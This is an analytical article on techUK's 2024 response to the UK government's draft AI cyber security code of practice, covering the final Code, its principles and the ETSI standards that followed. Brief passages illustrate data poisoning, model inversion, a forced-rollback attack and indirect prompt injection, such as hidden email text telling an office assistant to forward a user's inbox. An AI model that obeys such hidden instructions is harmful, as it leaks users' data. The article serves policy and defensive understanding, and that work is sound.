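# techUK's response to the UK AI cyber security code of practice

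## techUK, the government's proposal and how the response was made

techUK is the trade association of the United Kingdom's technology industry. techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) is, despite its title, the association's reply to a government consultation. In May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), at that time the ministry in charge of AI policy, published a draft code of practice on the cyber security of artificial intelligence (the draft Code). It contained 12 principles that companies building or running AI systems could adopt voluntarily. DSIT named the consultation the Call for Views and kept it open until 9 August, the day on which techUK replied. The final text, with 13 principles, came out on 31 January 2025 as DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) (the Code), and has since become the basis of a European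 standard.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT in July 2026. Dunlop's commentary for the Institute for Government think tank, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, describes how he split its work three ways, with AI policy going to the centre of government. techUK's chief executive, Julian David, had co-signed a letter warning Burnham against the change, according to Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup*. Although techUK criticised the draft Code, it worked closely with DSIT and wanted to keep the department.

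### Whom techUK speaks for

In 2024 techUK had over 1,000 member companies, which employed more than 700,000 people, about half of all jobs in the sector by its own estimate. Most were small or medium-sized, but some were FTSE 100 companies. Members included both AI developers and cyber security providers. techUK now says it has more than 1,100 members.

On its website, techUK promises to help members "to affect policy beneficial to their business", so its reply to DSIT is a piece of lobbying as well as a technical review. The reply can still be right, because the companies that would have to follow the Code are well placed to know which provisions they could not carry out. But members' interests differ, since a security requirement that raises a developer's costs also creates business for companies that sell security testing. A trade body has to write one response that represents both.

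techUK dealt with this by marking how widely members held an opinion. Some statements come from "techUK and its members", others from the majority of those who contributed, from "some members" or from a single member. A good many follow the phrase "it has been noted", which leaves them without an owner. Nowhere in the reply did techUK state how many companies contributed, or which ones. So when it reports a majority, this is a majority of an unknown number of contributors, drawn from a membership of over 1,000. That is decent evidence that an opinion was common among the companies that took part. It is no evidence of what most of the UK technology industry thought.

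The joint response also omits information that was too commercially sensitive for a collective and open document, which was one reason techUK encouraged members to send DSIT their own replies. When DSIT asked what the Code would cost to implement, techUK answered that it was "not best placed to answer this question", so members' complaints about burden appear in the response without figures.

DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) records 123 replies, many of them from trade or membership bodies that represented several stakeholders. DSIT analysed all replies by the same method and reported the results as shares of respondents, so an association with a thousand members would count the same as an academic writing alone. A techUK member that also replied under its own name was represented twice. The questionnaire offered the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know", which suit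 a single company better than a trade body whose members disagree.

### What the Code is meant to protect

Attackers can break into an AI system as they would any other software, through a stolen password or an unpatched server. DSIT argued for a separate code largely because of attacks that exploit how a model learns from and responds to data.

Data poisoning means adding malicious data to a model's training data. For example, if a bank trains a fraud detector on past transactions and a criminal adds fraudulent payments labelled "genuine", the detector may let similar payments through. DSIT warned that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

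Indirect prompt injection works on systems that follow written instructions. The attacker hides an instruction in something the system will read while it works. For example, a line of white text in an email might tell an office assistant to forward the user's inbox to an outside address. The user never sees the line, but the assistant may treat it as a command.

An attacker can also get data out of a model. For example, someone who questions a chatbot trained on a hospital's letters and studies the answers for long enough may be able to piece together details about a patient in those letters. DSIT used the terms "inference attack" and "model inversion" for this.

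In techUK's response, one member singled out manipulated training data and leaks of confidential data, and also raised denial of service, in which an attacker degrades a model until it is unusable.

It was less clear in 2024 how often such attacks happened outside the laboratory. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* cited a risk assessment with 22 examples of attacks on AI, but only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations by researchers. It also cited an IFF Research survey of 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no cyber security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure. The minister's foreword in the first version of the paper, DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, described the 47% as a share of organisations "who use AI". The survey does not support that, because its sample included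 businesses that were still considering AI and had little reason to have rules for securing it.

The Code covers risks to AI systems, not harm done with them. It applies to a bank's defences against a criminal who tricks its chatbot into revealing customer data, but leaves the criminal's use of a chatbot to write phishing emails to other policies. DSIT also excluded wider questions of AI safety and declined respondents' proposed additions on ethics and bias as out of scope. One techUK member had wanted the text to mention bias, transparency and accountability, while others wanted DSIT to confine it strictly to security and point to other sources for the rest. The final Code also exempts academics who create and test AI systems only for research.

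### A voluntary code, then a standard

The draft Code grew out of the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, published in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other partners. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines. DSIT rewrote them as specific actions and assigned responsibility for each to the developer who creates a model, the "system operator" who puts it to use in an organisation, or whoever controls the data.

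DSIT planned to finish the voluntary UK code and then submit it as the basis of a global standard to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an independent standards body with members in more than 60 countries. The department argued that the risks cross borders, and that a common standard would let buyers check whether a product was secure and let developers compete on security. It meant to deliver the text to ETSI in September 2024, but the Code was not ready until January 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the technical specification known as TS 104 223, followed in April 2025. In January 2026 ETSI (2026) announced its successor, EN 304 223, which has the higher status of a European Standard. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) explains that the institute had to consult the national standards bodies of over 30 European countries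 for this upgrade.

The Code follows an AI system through its life:

- **Design** takes up four principles, on training staff, building security in from the start, assessing threats and keeping humans responsible for the system.
- **Development** has five. Companies should know what assets they have, secure their infrastructure and their suppliers, document data and models, and test before release.
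- **Deployment** has a single principle, on what to tell users and how to support them after an incident.
- **Maintenance** has two, on security updates and on monitoring how the system behaves.
- **End of life** covers the disposal of data and models. DSIT added this stage and its one principle after the consultation; the draft Code stopped at maintenance.

Much of the argument between techUK's members and DSIT is about what kind of document this is. A code of practice, in the sense the members used, contains recommendations that describe good practice but let companies reach the same end by other means. A standard of the kind DSIT wanted from ETSI contains requirements, worded so that an assessor can check whether a product or an organisation meets them. Drafters use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under the Code, for example, developers *shall* ensure that every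 model they release has been tested as part of a security assessment, and they *should* use independent testers. A developer can therefore meet the Code by testing with its own staff, but not by skipping the test.

DSIT used both "shall" and "should" to match the wording of standards bodies. The Code defines "shall" as indicating "a requirement for the voluntary Code". DSIT explained in its response that nobody has to adopt the Code, but it expects those who do to meet at least all the "shall" provisions, so a company that meets only some of them cannot claim to comply. DSIT created no certification scheme because it thought industry should lead one, so at first there was only a company's own word that it followed the Code.

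techUK's members objected to the mixture. They cited BS 0, the rulebook for British standards, and argued that a text full of requirements is a standard whatever its title, while the draft Code lacked the procedures that standards bodies follow, such as a formal process for resolving comments. The point is partly one of labelling, since DSIT had announced from the start that the text was to become a standard. It has practical weight all the same. Companies read "shall" as something a customer or regulator may one day hold them to, and they wanted the safeguards of a standards process before that happened.

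### From May 2024 to January 2025

DSIT opened the Call for Views on 15 May 2024, in connection with the government's CyberUK conference, and at first allowed eight weeks, until 10 July. A week after the call opened, the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election for 4 July. On 24 May DSIT moved the deadline to 9 August, giving respondents twelve weeks in total, according to the change history of its consultation page, *Cyber security of AI* (2024).

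Few of those weeks were useful for discussion. Civil servants restrict their contacts before an election, and techUK reported that they could not engage with industry in that period. After the election brought in a new government, just over five weeks remained until the deadline, in the middle of the summer holidays, and for part of that time nobody outside the ministry could be sure that the consultation would go ahead. The new government had also announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which drew attention away from the voluntary AI code. Companies also had to read a draft code for software vendors, because DSIT was consulting on it at the same time and expected AI companies to follow both.

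techUK gathered its members' opinions in two ways. In a notice to them, techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*, it asked for contributions to the joint reply and encouraged companies to write to DSIT themselves. It also hosted an online workshop at which members could speak to DSIT officials directly, and used what they said there for its own text. The workshop lasted an hour and a half. techUK (2024) had planned it for 22 July and moved it to 29 July, eleven days before the deadline, and the invitation still carried a warning that DSIT was waiting for its new ministers to decide whether the consultations would continue. On 2 August DSIT updated its page to confirm that the Call for Views was open.

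In its reply, techUK wrote that it had been "more difficult for techUK to engage as many members as usual" in the time available, but it did not blame officials for events beyond their control. It added that even large companies with their own policy teams had struggled with the volume of government proposals. Small companies, which make up most of the membership, usually have no such team, and techUK noted that it had not been able to test one member's suggestion with its smaller members. Because the consultation was limited, the reply probably gives more weight to the views of companies with staff to spare, but nobody outside techUK can measure how much more without a list of contributors.

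DSIT published its response on 31 January 2025, together with the final Code and an implementation guide. It had commissioned the guide from the technology company Kainos after respondents asked for more practical detail. DSIT reported that 80% of those who answered the question supported the two-part plan, and that support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. techUK's *Government responds to call for views* told members about the publication and described the Code without evaluating it.

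In its August response, techUK said that it and its members broadly supported the principles and welcomed the aim of an international standard. Some members also agreed with the plan to write a UK code first, but most contributors saw no need for a new national code on the cyber security of AI, mainly because they thought the government should start by applying existing standards.

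## Whether AI needs its own security code

Most contributors argued against a separate code, starting from the claim that AI is software. techUK (2024) wrote that the overlap between secure AI and secure software "is total", because anyone who creates or deploys AI is creating or deploying software. It did not say how many members held this view. If the claim is right, the security rules for software already apply to AI, and the government only has to ask what to add.

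techUK's members believed that existing standards could be extended to cover AI. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, a company identifies its own risks and chooses controls against them, using a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, as a catalogue. A bank that launches a customer chatbot can therefore add prompt injection to its risks and choose a control without waiting for a new code. Members also pointed to ISO 42001 on AI governance, ISO standards on data quality and data assets, and the Secure Software Development Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was also drafting development practices specifically for generative AI.

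A separate code also has drawbacks. The UK is short of people who can secure AI systems, and techUK argued that national codes at odds with international standards would split this small workforce and hinder trade. Customers already insist on ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's frameworks, so a company that adopted the Code would have to work out how its requirements correspond to theirs. Most members therefore wanted the government to encourage the use of existing standards for AI, find out which controls they lack, and have those controls added during routine updates.

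### DSIT's answer

DSIT disputed the starting point in the introduction to the final Code, writing that AI "has distinct differences to software" and citing attacks such as data poisoning and the way AI systems manage data. A poisoned model may have no faulty line of code to patch, so developers need to know where its training data came from. The Code asks developers who train on public data to record the source and the date they obtained it. If someone later reports that a website was poisoned, those developers can check whether they used its data.

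techUK and DSIT both wanted AI-specific security controls but disagreed over which document should contain them. techUK accepted that AI brings some risks and controls of its own, and thought that DSIT's risk assessment had broadly captured them. DSIT had called software an integral part of how AI models and systems work, so the fact that AI is software does little to resolve the disagreement.

DSIT argued that standards bodies were paying only limited attention to baseline security for AI. It cited a literature review by the company Mindgard that found 45 different recommendations across 67 sources. The review supports the view of techUK's members that much of the advice already existed, but it also supports DSIT, because a company would have had to collect that advice from dozens of documents. DSIT's business survey supports its case more strongly. When IFF Research asked businesses whether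 they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. ISO/IEC 27001 relies on a company knowing which risks to list, and a buyer that expects no particular security features from its AI supplier probably does not know which risks those are.

Even so, adding to an existing standard might have filled that gap just as well as a new code. techUK did not estimate how long the maintenance route would take, and DSIT did not compare the two options in its response.

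Nobody had good evidence on cost. According to DSIT, 62% of the 65 organisations that answered the question expected financial or other effects from implementing the Code, but very few supplied data. DSIT replied that a successful attack costs more than good security. This comparison leaves out how likely an attack is and how much the Code would reduce that likelihood. DSIT also commissioned a study on skills and reported that a significant number of UK providers offered services matching parts of the Code. That suggests companies can buy help, though it does not address techUK's worry that specialists would have to divide their time between several frameworks.

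### Objections to the draft itself

Even members who could accept an AI code objected to this one. They complained that the draft Code was effectively a standard, and their objection was partly about procedure. techUK wanted DSIT to follow Annex 3 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which sets out good practice for bodies that write standards. Among other things, it asked for numbered lines, accountable editors, and policies on intellectual property and maintenance. techUK argued that by issuing requirements without these, the government undermined the national standards body, BSI, in its work on international alignment.

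DSIT explained its edits principle by principle when it published the final text, and ETSI has procedures of the kind techUK described. But ETSI applied those procedures only after the Code was published, so a company that adopted it in January 2025 took on requirements that had been through only DSIT's consultation.

techUK also reported agreement among its contributors that the draft was not mature enough to become an international standard. It had no case studies, for example, and advised developers to retest a model after a "major" update without defining one. The consultation as a whole gave some support to this criticism. Of the 107 respondents who said whether the draft was detailed enough, 45% answered yes, 32% no and 23% did not know. DSIT called the 45% "a majority", which it is not. Even those who answered yes most often used their comments to ask for more detail. DSIT added a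 glossary, a section on scope and the implementation guide.

techUK considered the draft too thin for a standard while "exceeding the necessary limitations for a useful code of practice". These criticisms are compatible because the first is about how precise the text is and the second is about how binding it is. For instance, the draft said that developers and system operators *shall* adopt "appropriate access controls". "Shall" is too strong for a code of recommendations, and "appropriate" is too vague for a standard because two assessors could look at the same system and disagree.

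The remedies conflict, however. More precise requirements would have made the draft a better standard but a worse code, and changing every "shall" to "should" would have weakened it as a standard while improving it as a code. techUK's contributors asked for definitions and practical detail, but one member already found several of the documentation duties too heavy. DSIT kept the requirements general and put the detail into the guide, saying that it did not want the Code to be prescriptive. This helps companies that want to follow the Code, but it is less useful to an assessor, because the final requirement for securing models and data is still "appropriate measures".

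techUK found that the draft AI code and the draft Software Vendors Code were "almost completely different from the principles on down", and that using both at once would take a significant effort. If AI is software with some extra risks, the AI code should contain the software code and add to it. techUK (2024) repeated the complaint in its reply to the software consultation, sent the same day. In that reply, its members promoted NIST's framework as the model for secure software development, partly because a US committee was already turning it into a national standard that could later become an international one.

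DSIT's solution, set out in *Cyber security codes of practice*, was to tell all technology providers to follow the software code as a baseline, and those whose products include AI to follow the AI code too. In the AI code, DSIT calls it an "addendum" to the software code, although the AI code came out first. The *Software Security Code of Practice* followed in May 2025, with 14 principles. According to National Law Review's *UK Government Publishes New Software and Cyber Security Codes of Practice*, it reflects NIST's framework where possible, so techUK's members got some of what they wanted on software. Suppliers of AI products now know which documents apply, but they still have to read two sets of principles side by side, as well as the Cyber Governance Code, which DSIT expects every organisation relying on digital services to follow.

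### Whether a voluntary code is enough

Some techUK members thought the proposal too weak. They doubted that a voluntary code would have "enough teeth" to influence the organisations that know least about security and so most need guidance. They said other non-regulatory schemes had lacked resources or been ignored by companies. They cited the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 as an example of good regulation, and hoped that any future law on AI models would adopt the draft's high-level principles.

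The UK's experience with connected consumer products supports them. The government issued a voluntary code for these products in 2018 and later made some of its provisions law. techUK says this was because too few companies had followed them. The trade publication ITPro also judged, in *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*, that the voluntary guidelines had failed. DSIT could cite its code for app stores as a better precedent, since it said all major operators were implementing it. But there are few major app stores, and a ministry can talk to each of them. The AI code is meant for any organisation that builds or deploys AI, which makes it more like the code for connected products.

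DSIT decided against regulation for now because it first wanted to understand the evidence better and build international agreement. It says its codes may lead to standards or domestic law.

techUK warned that this path can be slow, and put the time from voluntary code to regulation at "approximately 8 years" for connected products. It used the same figure in its software reply. The dates do not bear it out. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which then had responsibility for the subject, published DCMS's *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* (2018) on 14 October 2018. The Act received royal assent on 6 December 2022, according to DCMS's *What these notes do*, and UK government's *Secure by design* gives 29 April 2024 as the day the rules took effect. From the code to enforceable law took about five and a half years, or just over six if one counts from the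 draft of March 2018.

The total comes close to eight years only if the count starts in 2016. According to the official account in *Policy background*, that year's National Cyber Security Strategy committed the government to making most new online products "secure by default" by 2021. But the strategy was not a code of practice. *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*, techUK's guide for members, described the work as covering "the last 5 years" and started its account with the code.

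The mistake only slightly weakens techUK's argument. Five and a half years is still a long wait in a field as fast-changing as AI, and techUK cited the delay mainly to call for an education campaign in the meantime. DSIT had already considered a campaign and thought the Code would do more, since secure products leave less for users to do.

### What the support figures measure

DSIT went ahead largely because respondents supported the plan. Of the 116 who answered the question on the two-part plan, about 93 (80%) were in favour, about 13 were against, and the rest did not know. Between 101 and 108 respondents answered the question on each principle, and more than 80% of them supported it. Support was lowest for securing the supply chain and highest for training staff. DSIT relied on the overall result to turn down two opposite requests, one to work through other initiatives instead and another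 to make the requirements mandatory at once.

The 80% is hard to interpret because the question asked for a single answer on a UK code, a global standard based on it and the choice of ETSI. A company that wanted an international standard but no national code had no option that matched its view. Those who answered no also disagreed with each other. DSIT found that some thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to impose requirements immediately. Only 32 respondents, counting both sides, gave reasons.

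The figures for the principles are even weaker evidence on whether a code is needed, because DSIT asked whether each principle belonged in the Code, not whether there should be one. A respondent could think a code unnecessary and still want any code that was introduced to cover testing. In techUK's reply, for example, members supported the principle of designing systems for security, but most contributors saw no need for the Code.

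A trade body's reply combines the opinions of several companies and gives their reasons, but it made up less than one percentage point in DSIT's count. NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides, lists ten trade associations and nine membership bodies among the 123 respondents. They did not all represent the same interests. ACCA, for example, is a professional body for accountants, and its *Consultation* commended the initiative. Weighting each body's reply by the size of its membership would not help, since many members may have had no opinion.

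So the plan could have been popular among respondents even though most of techUK's contributors saw no need for a code. Neither DSIT's count nor techUK's reply establishes whether ISO/IEC 27001 could have served the same purpose, which is a technical question.

### The ETSI route

One techUK member objected to the choice of ETSI. The member argued that an international standard must at least be acceptable to the main trading blocs, and that the United States and China were very unlikely to accept one from a European standards organisation with a remit tied to the single market. The member said most market demand was for NIST's approach, which treats AI as part of general cyber security, and suggested that the UK work with NIST directly.

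DSIT answered that ETSI gives industry a key role, publishes its standards for free and usually works fast. It added that it was already collaborating with the US and taking part in other standards bodies. These are sensible reasons for choosing ETSI, but they do not address whether the US or China would accept an ETSI standard. DSIT had a precedent in the UK's code for connected products, which the UK had also taken to ETSI. The government calls the resulting standard, EN 303 645, the leading one worldwide for such products.

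ETSI published TS 104 223 less than three months after the Code. According to ETSI (2025), it expands the 13 principles into 72 that companies can track. A technical report, TR 104 128, provides guidance on applying them. The European Standard, EN 304 223, came out in December 2025 after national standards organisations had voted to approve it, the kind of formal process that techUK's members had found lacking in 2024.

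In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), techUK called the standard significant progress in aligning global standards and welcomed the opportunity to help DSIT spread cyber security principles. It did not revisit whether AI had needed its own security code. At that point ETSI was still working on TS 104 216, which covers how to assess conformity, and was preparing TR 104 159, a report applying the principles to generative AI. The government was due to align the UK Code with the new standard.

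National standards bodies in Europe began adopting the standard immediately. The Estonian catalogue lists ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) as valid from 31 December 2025, and the Slovenian edition of ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) appeared on 6 January. These bodies routinely adopt European Standards, so their adoption isn't evidence that companies are using the text.

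Much less is known about uptake outside Europe. In its announcement, ETSI called EN 304 223 the first "globally applicable" European Standard for AI cyber security, but named no country outside Europe that had adopted it and gave no figures on use. The NCSC's slides, from before the upgrade, listed adoption outside the EU as something still to work on, and alignment with the EU's AI Act as a reason for seeking a European Standard. That alignment makes the standard more useful to companies selling in the EU, but it doesn't address the member's doubts about the US and China, neither of which is known to have adopted the standard.

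## The changes techUK asked for and what the final Code says

techUK also commented on 11 of the draft's 12 principles. It called the comments indicative rather than a line-by-line analysis, and many came from a single member. DSIT explained its edits principle by principle, but it grouped respondents' comments into themes and did not attribute them. It is therefore possible to see where the final Code agrees with techUK, and often what reason DSIT gave, but rarely whose comment prompted the change.

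### Who has to do what

DSIT's draft named four groups. *Developers* create an AI model or system. *System Operators* deploy one in their own infrastructure or for a customer under contract. *Data Controllers* control the permissions and integrity of the data that the system depends on. *End-users* are the employees and UK consumers who use the system. One company can belong to several groups. Of the 109 respondents who answered the question on these groups, 62% agreed with them, a lower share than for any of the principles.

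The term "Data Controller" caused trouble because in UK data protection law, a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The draft used the term for all data. For example, a factory might train a model on temperature readings to predict when its machines will fail. No personal data is involved, so there is no controller in the legal sense, but under the draft the factory would still have a "Data Controller". Where personal data is involved, a company could mistake the Code's voluntary duties for its legal ones.

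Some of techUK's members wanted to remove the category, and one wanted it labelled as specific to AI. DSIT kept the category but renamed it *Data Custodian*, citing "considerable feedback" about the legal meaning. It also extended the definition to those who set policies for using data. This fits techUK's comment that data governance is often a matter of company policy rather than one person's decision.

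The final Code moved away from techUK's position on End-users. techUK found their responsibilities unclear and wanted as little of the burden as possible to fall on them. The draft definition already said that they were "not expected or required to implement this Code". DSIT removed that statement from the final version, and provision 5.4 now includes End-users among those who *shall* protect sensitive data. DSIT explained that some respondents had pointed to clear responsibilities for some end-users. That is reasonable for an employee who might paste customer records into a chatbot, but consumers are also End-users, and few of them will read the Code.

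DSIT also added a fifth group, *Affected Entities*, for people and technologies that an AI system affects only indirectly. It did not add the internal auditor that one techUK member had proposed.

### Building on another company's model

Many companies now build AI products without training a model. For example, a retailer might create a shopping assistant that sends customers' questions to another company's language model. The retailer writes the assistant's instructions and connects it to the order database, but does not train the model further.

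Under the draft, the retailer is a System Operator because it deploys the assistant. It has to check the model provider's security, assess threats, prepare an incident plan and be able to restore the assistant after an attack. The draft is less clear on whether the retailer is also a Developer. It meets the definition because it has created an AI system, but DSIT's table of examples classed an organisation that "only uses third-party AI components" as a System Operator. As a Developer, the retailer would also have to list attackers' motives, document its "model design" and provide security updates where possible, although the model belongs to someone else.

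One techUK member wanted to distinguish companies like this retailer from those that customise a model. The member suggested defining Developers as those "responsible for creating or further training an AI model and/or system". If DSIT had followed the member's intention, the retailer would have had only a System Operator's duties. But the suggested wording would still have made the retailer a Developer, because it created an AI system.

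In the final Code, a Developer is anyone responsible for "creating or adapting" a model or system. DSIT said it added "adapting" to reflect the open-source market. The change makes the retailer more likely to count as a Developer, since connecting a model to a database and giving it instructions could be called adapting it. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* treats such companies as Developers. One of its examples is a small retailer with a chatbot built on an outside model. Under the Developers' provisions, that retailer should, for instance, keep a record of changes to its prompts and block functions it does not need, such as speech.

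The duties became easier for such a company to carry out. It now has to document its "system design" instead of its "model design", so it can describe what it built without knowing how the model works inside. It also has to test the assistant before release and log what happens when people use it.

### The disputed duties

The table's first column uses the draft's numbering. techUK cited the duty to restore a system as 5.5, but it was 5.3 in the draft.

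| Draft Code | Comment in techUK's response | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Role of "Data Controller" | Some members: remove it. One member: mark it as specific to AI | New name, "Data Custodian", and a wider definition |
| 3.1.2: Developers shall list attackers' motives and possible routes | One member: too much paperwork | No such provision; DSIT moved it to the guide |
| 5.3: System Operators shall be able to restore a known good state | One member: an old state may be open to new attacks | 5.3.1: "should" replaces "shall"; no warning about old weaknesses |
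| 8.1: Developers shall keep an audit trail of model design and maintenance plans | One member: too burdensome. Other member(s): detailed records are critical | 8.1: still "shall", but for system design; Developers should also share the documents |
| 8.1.1: These documents should include cryptographic hashes or signatures | One member: explain their purpose | 8.1.2: Developers shall release hashes so that others can check components |
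| 9.2.1: Developers shall work with System Operators on testing after deployment | No owner given: a heavy burden if it covers every customer | 9.2: System Operators shall test before deployment, with Developers' support |
| 10.2: Developers should support users after an incident, through a process agreed in contracts | One member: most contracts are not negotiable | 10.3: still refers to contracts; applies to System Operators too |
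| 10.3.2: Developers shall tell users about additional functions and allow an opt-out | One member: disproportionate. Another: System Operators should tell users | 10.2.2: System Operators shall tell users about security updates; no opt-out |
| 11.3: Developers should test a "major" update as if it were a new model | No owner given: "major" is unclear, and so is who would check | 11.2: still no definition; the new tests are about security |
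| 12.1: System Operators should log all inputs and outputs | One member: exempt models that run on a device | 12.1: they "shall" log "system and user actions"; no exemption |

DSIT removed the list of attackers' motives and routes because it did not want the Code to be too prescriptive, but developers still have to analyse threats. The guide advises them to document each threat in detail, including its likelihood, severity and countermeasures, which could take as much work as the original list. Companies may meet the Code in other ways. For small teams, the guide suggests reusable templates and free diagram tools instead of a formal review.

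techUK's members disagreed about the audit trail, and DSIT sided with those who valued detailed records. It also added that Developers should share the documentation with System Operators and Data Custodians. This helps, for example, a bank that buys a fraud detector and wants to know what data the supplier used to train it. DSIT recommended sharing rather than requiring it because it could be complicated for some Developers.

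A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A company that downloads a model can calculate its hash and compare it with the one the Developer released. In the draft, hashes were one item in a list of things to document. One techUK member asked what they were for, and the final Code gives the purpose but also makes releasing them compulsory for anyone who follows it. The Code no longer mentions signatures, which is a loss because an attacker who replaces a model on a website may be able to replace the hash next to it as well, but cannot forge a digital signature without the Developer's private key.

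#### Incidents, opt-outs and updates

One member argued that incident support and the opt-out were both disproportionate because many customers of a cloud service share the same contract. This argument is stronger for the opt-out, since the supplier may have to maintain a separate version to let one customer refuse a new function. It can add the same incident support process to its standard terms. DSIT kept the sentence on contracts and extended the support to Affected Entities, many of whom will have no contract with the supplier.

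DSIT dropped the opt-out. The reason it gave was the difficulty of implementing the provision for open-source models, not contracts. Under the final Code, System Operators have to tell End-users before updating a model, but users have no right to refuse the change. If an update lets an office assistant read web pages, for example, those pages become a new route for indirect prompt injection, and a customer who does not want that risk may have to stop using the assistant.

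The Code still does not define "major", even in its new glossary, so developers can decide for themselves when to retest. A careless developer may decide that hardly any update is major. The amount of code changed is a poor guide, because rewriting one sentence of an assistant's instructions can alter its behaviour more than a large software patch.

#### Restoring an old weakness

The member who commented on restoring systems worried that attackers could deliberately cause a rollback. Suppose version 4 of an assistant fixes a weakness in version 3. An attacker who cannot break into version 4 makes it crash, and the operator restores version 3 because it worked well before. The attacker can then use the old weakness.

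DSIT changed this duty from "shall" to "should", saying this was "to reflect feedback", and added a requirement for disaster recovery plans that cover attacks on AI. Neither change deals with the member's concern, because an operator can still restore version 3 without fixing it. An operator that ignores the recommendation may also have nothing to restore. It would have been better to keep "shall" and tell operators to check the old version for known weaknesses before restoring it.

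### Logging on a phone

One techUK member argued that most of the monitoring duties should not apply to models that run on a user's device. For example, a phone might summarise incoming messages with a model stored on the phone. The manufacturer never receives the messages, which is a large part of the appeal. To collect all inputs and outputs, it would need a copy of every message and summary. It could leave these copies on the phone instead, but then it could not search them for attacks, and anyone who broke into the phone would find a second copy of the messages.

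The draft was less strict than the objection implies. It only recommended logging, and only "in line with privacy and data protection requirements". It is also doubtful whether the manufacturer was a System Operator, because the definition refers to an organisation's own infrastructure and the phone belongs to the user. An employer that gives its staff phones with the assistant fits the definition better.

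In the final Code, System Operators *shall* log "system and user actions", and the provision no longer mentions privacy. DSIT described this as a slight amendment to clear up confusion about "inputs and outputs", but did not mention that a recommendation had become a requirement.

The new wording allows a less intrusive log. The phone could record that it summarised a message at 9:14 and which version of the model it used, without keeping the message. This avoids most of the privacy problem but makes it harder to investigate an indirect prompt injection, because the message with the hidden instruction is the main evidence.

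A complete exemption for devices would have gone too far, though, because if the assistant can also send emails or make payments, its owner needs a record of what it did. The Code could have required a log of such actions and let users decide whether to keep the content of their messages.

### The additions techUK wanted

techUK asked DSIT either to expand the principle on threat modelling to include risk management or to write a separate principle on it. DSIT added risk management to the title and text of Principle 3, saying that respondents considered it a key part of the design phase. But techUK also wanted companies to decide, based on risk, which requirements apply to which product, and suggested aligning the Code with the risk classes in the EU's AI Act. The final Code has no risk classes. A company that follows it has to meet the same "shall" provisions for a feature that sorts holiday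 photos as for a fraud detector.

System Operators have some freedom in choosing controls, since they may consider cost and their tolerance for risk. For example, the guide rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents.

techUK members called data governance a key omission. They wanted organisations to decide formally whether AI was the right tool and whether their data was suitable for it. One member also proposed a matrix showing who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. DSIT added neither a data governance principle nor the matrix, but it strengthened the assessment companies make before creating a system. Companies now have to document the security risks and how they will reduce them, as well as the business need. Sotiropoulos goes further and advises chatbot developers to consider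 whether a simpler algorithm would be enough and to use data governance checklists.

The guide gives practical detail for four kinds of project: a chatbot built on an outside model, a fraud detector, a large language model sold through an API, and a small organisation's open-access model. For each provision, it describes the risk, suggests measures for each project and lists relevant frameworks. This partly meets two other suggestions in techUK's response, to map the Code's actions to existing frameworks and to explain the aim of each principle. techUK had also mentioned case studies. The guide's projects are invented, and real ones could have shown what the measures cost and whether they worked.

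Neither the Code nor the guide explains how to judge compliance. Sotiropoulos left this out because standards bodies have their own process for it. But the guide tells companies to ask their cloud and model providers for evidence that they follow the Code, although nobody had yet defined what would count as evidence. If a provider has none, a small team can read the provider's documentation and record its findings on a wiki page. techUK had also asked how the government would measure uptake. DSIT had said in the draft that it intended to measure this, but its response gave no plan.

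In the draft, DSIT promised to review the Code when technology, risks or regulation changed. A comment in techUK's response called for a review mechanism, but the final Code does not repeat the promise. In its press notice, DSIT (2025) committed only to updating the Code and the guide to mirror ETSI's documents. techUK also recommended a permanent way to consult industry on standards. DSIT listed continual consultation among the frequent requests and replied that it would explore how best to involve industry in future updates.

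### Evidence of techUK's influence

The final Code comes closest to techUK's wording in a minor provision. The draft said Developers "shall take steps to validate" that a system contains the controls specified by the Data Controller. techUK proposed "should take steps to verify", and the final Code has "should verify". DSIT did not explain why it weakened the duty, and did not adopt techUK's proposal to accept equivalent solutions.

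In another provision, the draft referred to data that a system "was controlled on". Both techUK's version and the final Code have "trained on" instead. But "controlled on" looks like a slip that any careful reader might have corrected.

One member also wanted DSIT to remove references to legal requirements, such as data protection impact assessments, unless it cited them accurately. DSIT deleted the provision on these assessments, explaining that respondents did not want data protection rules in that principle.

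Other respondents also asked for several of the larger changes that techUK wanted. DSIT described requests to change the opt-out and the list that included hashes as "frequently cited", meaning that at least 15% of respondents to a question raised them. techUK did not claim to have influenced the Code when it came out. Its members had also spoken to DSIT at the July workshop, and some may have sent their own replies, so a change first suggested by a member may not have come from techUK's response.

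## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and suppliers of AI

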